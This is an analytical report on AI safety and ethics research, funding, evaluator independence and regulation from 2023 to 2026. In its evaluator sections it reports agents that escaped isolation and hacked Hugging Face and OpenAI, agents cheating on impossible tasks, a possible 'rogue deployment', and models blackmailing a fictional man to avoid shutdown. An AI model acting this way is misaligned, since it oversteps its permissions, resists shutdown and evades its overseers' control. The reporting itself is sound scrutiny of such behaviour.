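Relative to their output, companies published a third as much as universities on misinformation but twice as much on accuracy. Their commercial interests could explain both differences. A customer who catches a chatbot inventing facts may stop paying for it, while a false news story mostly hurts people who aren't customers. Companies and universities published equally little on behaviour, which covers persuasion, flattery and addictive design. Companies therefore neglect only some of the harms of products in use, and universities neglect some of the same ones.

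The keywords are crude. "Phishing" counts as misinformation, and reward hacking, a standard topic in AI safety, counts as an effect on behaviour. A paper about helping clinicians write notes would count under medicine, and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. When a row of the table has only six or eight company papers, a slightly different keyword list could change the result. Companies may also study misinformation without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind has slowed its publications to protect its lead.

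Paper counts also understate how much companies influence what other researchers read. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choice of topics on commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. In their account, alignment and testing both come from existential-risk philosophy, which treats the model itself as the danger and so makes its everyday use seem less important. They do not test this claim. Their definition of alignment includes making a system functional and helpful, which every company that sells a chatbot wants, regardless of its founders' views on extinction.

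Their own data could provide a rough test of whether ideology or commercial motives moved companies toward alignment research. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind worried about superintelligence from the start, while Meta and Microsoft came to AI as ordinary technology companies. If Meta and Microsoft moved toward alignment just as quickly, commercial motives would be the simpler explanation. Meta would be hard to assess, though, because the data include only 64 of its papers. Another result already counts against a special role for ideology in companies. When they asked two language models to sort the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with products in use, and the proportion was roughly the same for universities as for companies.

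The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study. The Omidyar Network also belongs to a coalition that wants to reduce AI companies' control over the technology. These ties are a reason to compare the study's counts with those of other teams, though they don't make the counts wrong.

### Separate camps and shrinking camps

Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship links stay within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. They write in their summary that 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers.

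This makes the link between the camps look fragile, but most co-author networks depend on a few people who write with many others. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the chains. The real figure is only slightly higher, though the difference is more than chance would explain.

The number of co-authorship links between researchers is better evidence that the safety and ethics groups are separate. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

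Finding out whether safety research displaces ethics research requires measuring how much of each is done from year to year. Co-authorship patterns can't settle the question, even if the two camps never write papers together. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely do, and that isn't evidence that research on the heart reduces research on the skin. Co-authorship could also rise while ethics research shrinks. If half of all ethics researchers joined safety teams and kept writing with their old colleagues, there would be far more links between the camps, but ethics research would have lost half its people.

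The two camps' subjects may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of the two camps' papers have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Both camps now study unreliable benchmarks, missing information about training data, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the similarity may come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

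### Whether ethics research shrank

The most detailed yearly counts come from Silva and Oduro (2026), two open critics of the AI safety community. In *Whose Safety?*, they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language processing in general and three specialising in ethics. They define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and leave out general work on reliability.

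| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Ethics research grew faster than the conferences did. Safety research grew about ten times as fast as ethics research and overtook it in 2025. It rose most steeply after the warnings of 2023, from 160 papers that year to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

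Silva and Oduro write that AI safety is "overshadowing AI ethics". Their figures support this only in part. At the seven general conferences, which matter most for a career in computer science, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. But the number of ethics papers at these conferences rose from at most 318 in 2020 to 836 in 2025. Silva and Oduro had no reason to overstate this growth, since it weakens their argument, so their evidence for it is fairly convincing.

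The classification is less certain. A second language model agreed with the first on nearly all decisions about which papers to consider, but only moderately on which of those were centrally about safety or ethics. One of the researchers checked the disputed labels by hand and sided with the original classification in 73% of cases. Errors of this size could change which field was ahead in 2025, when the two fields were only 69 papers apart, but they couldn't turn the nearly fourfold increase in ethics papers into a decline.

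The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a second set of counts, based on keywords and covering six conferences. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on fairness and bias rose from 212 to 462, and those on security and safety rose from 276 to 641, so both slightly more than doubled. The report also shows a much less dramatic long-term rise in safety research, from 168 papers in 2020 to 641 in 2025, because its category includes older work on protecting systems from attack, such as papers about fooling image classifiers. Whether safety research has grown much faster than fairness research or at a similar rate depends largely on whether that work is counted.

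*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on AI bias, found 53 from 2021 and 145 from 2023. General methods for reducing bias and work on language models drove the increase, while research on bias in medical AI stayed steady. The obvious cause of the growth is ChatGPT and similar products, which gave researchers something new to study in both bias and extinction risk. Both fields could therefore grow even if the fear of extinction took some researchers away from bias.

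Nobody can observe how many ethics papers there would have been without the warnings, but it helps to ask where the new safety researchers came from. In 2025, about 88% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's sample were about neither safety nor ethics. New safety researchers most likely came from the much larger group working on other topics, and would otherwise have made models faster or more accurate. For example, a student who works on the inner structure of neural networks can call her next paper interpretability without giving up a project on biased hiring software.

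Roytburg and Miller's data would allow a better test of the distraction claim. Someone could take the researchers who had used terms from both fields, order their papers by date, and count how many wrote about ethics before 2023 and switched to safety afterwards, and how many switched the other way. If most switched to safety, that would support the claim even though ethics research has grown.

### What the new safety papers are about

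Most of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified are about subjects other than extinction, although critics and defenders both tend to assume that more safety research means more research on extinction. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, accounts for 35% of the papers. Another 19% are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% are about training models to behave as intended.

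Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with biological risks, dangerous capabilities, models that scheme against their users, or ways to control a model that can't be trusted. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophes the field warns about are nearly absent from its published research.

That overstates the gap, because researchers also study how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, how goal-directed machines behave in theory, and how models act after someone deliberately trains them to misbehave. All three subjects come from the worry that people might lose control of AI, and including them raises the total to 181 papers, or 8%. Many researchers also work on interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive model, even if their abstracts mention only the technique. Much of the work on scheming appears in company reports or on web forums, which the study doesn't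 cover.

But research that can help prevent extinction can also be useful to companies, and most of it is. A method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent also protects the company that sells it from embarrassment. The growth of safety research is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become preoccupied with extinction. The spread of AI products, whose makers need them to follow instructions, would explain it equally well.

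Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence that safety research leaves people out. In their abstracts, 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The share hardly changed as the field grew. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Their definitions explain part of this result, because they normally classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics. To get around this, they also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of field. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others studied measures meant to make AI safer and found that filters for toxic language, and alignment training itself, can harm people who speak African American English. A safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss these results.

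Silva and Oduro think the narrow definition spreads from company policy into research. Frontier developers publish frameworks listing the model abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. Companies then build tests for the listed risks, and researchers use those tests. This influence on research is plausible, since people study what they can measure. But Silva and Oduro don't show that the frameworks came first, and the companies may have listed risks that safety researchers were already studying.

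### Comparing the money

Funding for work on AI risk is harder to count than papers. Some totals include advocacy and education while others cover only laboratory research, and a five-year pledge can't be compared directly with one year's grants. The table lists some of the larger sums and what each covers. These sums can't be added up to give a yearly budget for either camp.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it includes |
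|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly safety** | | | |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | A call for proposals in early 2025, expected to spend this within five months | Technical safety research in 21 areas |
| US National Science Foundation with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $10.9 million | Awards announced in 2023 | University research on making autonomous and generative systems safe |
| British government | £100 million | Initial budget, announced in April 2023 | The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute |
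| **Mainly near-term harms** | | | |
| US National Science Foundation with Amazon | $20 million | Three years from 2019 | University research on fairness |
| British research councils | £31 million | Programme announced in 2023 | Responsible AI UK, a network led by universities |
| Ten foundations | More than $200 million | Pledge of November 2023 | Democracy and rights, work, accountability, AI in the public interest and international rules |
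| Humanity AI (ten foundations) | $500 million | Five years from October 2025 | Democracy, education, work, security and the arts |

Humanity AI is the largest of these commitments, at an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network among the members. At least six of the ten members had also joined the 2023 pledge. Adding the two sums could count some money twice, if a grant can count towards both.

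The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the coalition as an attempt to reduce the developers' control over AI. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". This is close to the crowding-out claim, but the foundations were responding to the companies' power rather than to the people who warn about extinction, many of whom would agree with Palfrey.

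Much of the $500 million won't pay for research, because the coalition also supports artists, teachers and labour groups. Its members' shared fund had awarded only $8 million by May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The members may have spent more on their own, since each foundation also keeps making separate grants, as Klein (2026) notes in *MacArthur's $500M Humanity AI Bet*, a post on a website for grant seekers. Without a list of those grants, outsiders can't tell how much of the $500 million is new money.

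Open Philanthropy's $40 million also leaves out training and policy work, such as the almost $28 million that RAND and the Horizon fellowships received from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in 2023, not counting a gift to RAND for biosecurity. Donations from people who work at AI companies aren't included either. Philanthropists give large amounts to both camps, but these figures don't show which camp gets more.

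Funding for existential-risk research takes money from research on AI's present harms only if both depend on the same budget. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include global health and the welfare of farm animals. If it had never taken up AI, its AI money would more likely have gone to malaria nets or campaigns against battery cages than to research on biased hiring software. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely could fairly call the AI funding a distraction from present harms, but those harms would be disease and animal suffering rather than biased software.

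Government science budgets are a better place to look for competition between the camps, since the same officials fund both. The National Science Foundation's programmes on fairness and on safe systems both had outside funders with links to the AI industry. Amazon, which sells AI, helped to pay for the first, and Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, helped to pay for the second. In Britain the government gave the taskforce three times as much as Responsible AI UK. But it announced both sums within about two months of each other, and the difference between them doesn't show that Responsible AI UK would have received more without the taskforce.

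### Company budgets and company data

Both camps' funding is small compared with what companies spend. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024. That covers everything from chips to self-driving cars, and Alphabet doesn't say how much goes to safety or fairness. If 1% did, Alphabet would spend almost as much on them in one year as Humanity AI has promised over five.

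Companies that merely use AI also spend a lot on preventing harm. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of companies with revenues of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on putting responsible AI into practice, and 22% expected to spend at least $50 million. This money pays for specialists, software and lawyers. It may well protect customers, but it adds little to public knowledge if the companies don't publish what they learn.

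These sums fit the crowding-out claim better than anything in the comparison between safety and ethics, because they show that companies could outspend every independent funder. The citation counts suggest that the research companies do publish gets most of the attention. But the sums don't show that independent research has shrunk. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, universities still published more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies did.

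Researchers can't buy some of the most important evidence because AI companies keep it private. The companies know what people ask their chatbots, when the answers go wrong and which users come back every night. Independent researchers mostly have to rely on press reports of accidents and a few public collections of conversations. Releasing these records might expose a company to lawsuits or help its competitors, so companies have good reasons to withhold them.

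Strauss and colleagues want companies with high-risk products to provide secure access to these records, with personal details protected. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would get some legal protection for what they share. The proposal is modeled on American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions but protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

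This would help researchers who study manipulation by a deceptive model as much as those who study ordinary dependence on a friendly one. The need is greatest for research on how chatbots affect their users. Strauss and colleagues found no papers about addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them among the 22 papers on behaviour in their table.

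## Safety institutes and evaluators that depend on AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A few outside evaluators get to see what AI companies keep private. They test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, often before release. Most work for small non-profits, specialist companies or government institutes. Their reports, if reliable, add independent evidence to a debate that the companies would otherwise dominate. But companies that can shape the reports gain an unearned reputation for openness, which is a form of amplification.

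The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she thought someone neutral should do the testing. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early statement that METR's first tests were informal pilots, for which companies provided access and computing credits without any lasting commitment.

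### What evaluators need from companies

Evaluators need access to a model before its release, because later tests can't affect the decision to release it. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can withhold early access next time without breaking any promise. It can also limit in advance what a review covers. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could turn its open model gpt-oss to dangerous uses. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved its tests or added new ones, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR made 17 recommendations, which may all have been good, but the time limit excluded any fix that needed two months' work.

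The second thing evaluators need is computing power. METR used about $400,000 of free credits in six days when it investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. During that work, OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. A company that wanted a shallow investigation could leave the limit unchanged, and the evaluator would find less.

Evaluators also need permission to publish, since their work exposes them to trade secrets. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control, which protects its conclusions. Readers who can't see the evidence still have to take those conclusions on trust. Some of METR's dealings with companies may also stay confidential. Its *How we protect confidential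 information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to known only to a few staff, and covers METR's relationships with companies and its own funding.

Employees have less freedom than evaluators. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely checked papers for unflattering implications, and that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. He thought this affected which projects people started.

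A company that knows what is in a test can also spoil it by training a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts.

### Three policies on conflicts of interest

METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI (a research group that runs benchmarks and tracks trends in AI) have different policies on money from AI companies. The table draws on METR's own published policies, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

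| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment from AI companies** | None | Normally asks for the market rate, never dependent on the result; no other grants or investments from clients | Accepts contracts, aiming to charge at least what consultants do |
| **Free computing** | Accepts large amounts | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Staff shareholdings** | General commitment to reduce conflicts and disclose the rest | Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it | Not covered; Epoch itself owns some AI and chip shares |
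| **Company review before publication** | Companies may withhold non-public information | Not covered | Looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners |

METR has the strictest rule on payment, and it also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the rule is expensive because METR needs people who could work for those developers and has to compete with them on salary. Free computing, however, is still payment in kind. It is less tempting than cash because METR can't pay salaries with it, but some investigations would be impossible without it.

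Apollo defends charging for evaluations by arguing that evaluation should become an ordinary profession, as it is in older industries. A paid evaluator can hire staff without waiting for donors. But a client who expects a bad result can hire a different evaluator next time, and a rule against tying payment to results doesn't prevent that.

Epoch says it holds its shares as a hedge, because they gain value in the situations where its work matters most. They also give Epoch, which publishes statistics about AI, a small financial interest in good news about the field.

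### FrontierMath

Epoch did not at first disclose OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, a collection of original and very difficult mathematics problems that it presented in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and Epoch kept them secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. On the same day Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper. Many of the mathematicians learned of the support only then, or from an online argument in January.

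OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and could see the questions and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had kept Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems. Epoch then prepared a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

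Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but it could have gained an advantage without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. The contributors still had a fair complaint, because they had given their work to a public test without knowing that a company with a product to sell would own it.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what each paid. Its conduct since the scandal is somewhat reassuring, because it has published a result that was awkward for a client. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to customers and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap arose partly because OpenAI had used more computing power and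 a different set of problems.

### Government institutes

Government testers also had to stay on good terms with AI companies, because the British and American institutes that came out of the Bletchley summit started without any legal power to demand a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to early access. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let the American institute test major new models before and after release.

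The American institute then handed some of the work to Scale AI, which also sold training data to AI developers. Scale announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that the two would design tests together, and that developers could have Scale run them and then choose whether to show the government the results, so a developer could withhold bad ones. Four months after the announcement, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion.

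Companies also help pay for research in Britain. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of £15 million for outside researchers. Its partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing worth up to £5 million. The institute also funds METR. A grant from the Alignment Project is a reasonable option for a researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic, because a government body stands between her and the company, but Anthropic still has a reason to care about what the fund supports.

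The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025, and the changes affected their work on near-term harms. Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked in a speech during the Bletchley summit whether a deepfake used by an abusive partner wasn't existential for the woman it threatened. Harris announced the American institute in the same speech, so its founders at least meant "safety" to cover such cases. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though a new team would study crimes such as fraud and child abuse. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

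The politics of that year explain this better than distraction does, even though each institute has a limited budget and dropped bias from its agenda while keeping the dangerous abilities of advanced models on it. In March, Wired had reported that new instructions to the American institute's research partners dropped "AI safety" as well as "AI fairness", and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Britain renamed its institute three days after joining the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. Concern about extinction can't explain why the word "safety" disappeared too, but it may have made bias easier to drop, since an institute built around frontier models had never treated bias as its main business.

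### People and gifts

People often move between the institutes, evaluators, AI companies and funders. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and by late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the American institute. Transformer reports that he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and of the careers site 80,000 Hours. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its technology chief, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

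People also moved to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in early 2025. He was already married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Rishi Sunak, who had founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

An institute can hardly test advanced models without people who have built some, so an evaluator may be judging former colleagues or a possible next employer. Owning shares in a developer makes this conflict of interest worse. A safety researcher at a developer who recommends a delay could lose more from the fall in her shares than she earns in a year. People in the field reasonably reply that paying safety staff less than everyone else would push some of them into making models more powerful, but developers could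 pay them equally in cash instead of shares.

Shares in AI companies may soon matter even to people who own none, because some shareholders have promised to give large sums away. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match those donations. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It promised to spend $25 billion on health research and on "AI resilience", which includes protection against risks from AI.

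A rough calculation shows how large this money could become next to existing grants. Coefficient Giving had spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024 when Transformer counted in late 2025, or roughly $100 million a year. In February 2026 Forbes estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had about $7 billion. Eighty percent of their combined wealth comes to about $39 billion. Suppose they give away 5% of that each year, or almost $2 billion:

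| Share of the founders' giving that goes to AI safety | Amount per year | As a share of this money and Coefficient Giving's together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | 16% |
| 5% | $98 million | 49% |
| 20% | $392 million | 80% |

The founders might give everything to hospitals or wait years before giving, and the shares could lose most of their value. The table also leaves out employees, the OpenAI Foundation and all other donors to AI safety. Still, the middle row would be reached if one founder in seven gave a third of their share of this money to AI safety. Coefficient Giving is also tied to company shares, because Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic stake to charity.

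Evaluators who refuse money from AI companies would still find it hard to avoid donors with ties to those companies. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It receives gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round. Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations whose size Epoch lists.

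If a large part of the field's money comes from Anthropic shares, a report that halves Anthropic's value also cuts the next round of grants. Evaluators could notice this without any donor complaining. Donors could remove most of the problem by selling the shares early and putting the money into ordinary investments, though they would miss any later gains in the shares.

### Reports that embarrassed their hosts

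Policies and funding show where pressure on evaluators could come from, but what evaluators publish is better evidence of whether they give in to it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the most demanding case so far. It examines the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

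METR's report was embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had known since early July that agents were abusing the software they used to exchange messages. It wiped the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were communicating again by the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's. OpenAI's account was 37 pages long and METR's was 91. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's version in advance.

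OpenAI had more control over the questions than over the answers. It set the dates to be covered, which left out message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, how training had produced it, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because a third or more of the target programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, and it also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the people who designed the test.

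METR couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. METR had to rely on another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training and allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR said that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

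METR wrote in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies and had been aware that the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR thus confirmed a kind of pressure that critics usually have to infer, though outsiders can't tell how much it softened the wording.

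Readers on the web forum LessWrong discussed the report under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and disagreed about whether to call it independent. One argued that no other industry would, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse METR access next time. He wanted investigators to have the powers of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete, and that the alternative was OpenAI's account alone. Both points hold, so METR's findings deserve a good deal of trust on the questions it could ask, but OpenAI deserves no credit on those it ruled out.

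The report is one of several such cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the main finding of the Frontier Risk Report was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without anyone's knowledge. This finding must have been unwelcome to the four companies. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and disclosed that they had found new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic. But companies that agree to such tests can present themselves as responsible, so they can benefit even when the results are bad.

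Delays in publication are harder to interpret, because a busy evaluator can cause them as easily as a company's lawyers can. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and METR published a summary of its review eleven weeks later, long after most people had decided whether to use the model. METR published its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model was released.

Government evaluators have embarrassed the AI safety community. In July 2025 researchers at the British institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users. They thought many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated claims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional man who planned to shut them down. Aengus Lynch, the experiment's lead author, said the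 researchers had closed off the model's other options one by one to produce a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". He defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. David Sacks used the criticism to dismiss the whole line of research. The institute would hardly have published such criticism if its job were to promote fear of AI.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided because no common rules exist.

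Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. The signatories have a commercial interest in keeping consultants out, but they are right about the conflict of interest, because Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. Anthropic says the rules on funding aren't settled and that it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

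OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research group) and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could work against their developers without anyone noticing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

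These terms improve on METR's in August, which let OpenAI remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. They are weaker on what employees say, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but objects that they get selected material for particular questions, which falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

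Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make work harder for evaluators who rely on frank conversations with employees.

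OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use, so they will do little to help researchers who study bias or people's dependence on chatbots. If embedded evaluation becomes the main way for outsiders to examine a developer's internal work, the choice of questions will determine which risks there is independent evidence about.

Better access also can't fix a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about a model outside the test setting. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the problem was, as always, money and who would pay the evaluators.

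From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The developers will still choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with accountants, but they will no longer be able to go without an auditor after an unwelcome report.

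## Election money and the charge of regulatory capture, 2025 to 2026

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who is elected to write laws like the one in Illinois. A public quarrel about their motives broke out in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for the wave of state AI bills, which he said was hurting startups.

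### Did the law that Anthropic supported protect Anthropic?

Dario Amodei answered a week later. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom signed that September, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

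The exemption exists but is narrower than he suggested. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious incidents. Companies above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face fines, of up to $1 million per violation. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

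Among the companies SB 53 covers, the smaller ones spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance. If compliance costs $5 million a year in staff and lawyers, that is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached the threshold, but only 0.07% for Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of about $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote. So Sacks has a point about growing companies. But training a single frontier model can cost many times $5 million, so the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance.

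Anthropic voluntarily published a plan of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published theirs. SB 53 stops all three from dropping their plans to save time. This may also benefit Anthropic, because it helps any company that would have kept its plan anyway. A legislator worried about a race between the companies would want the same thing, so the benefit doesn't show what Anthropic's motive was.

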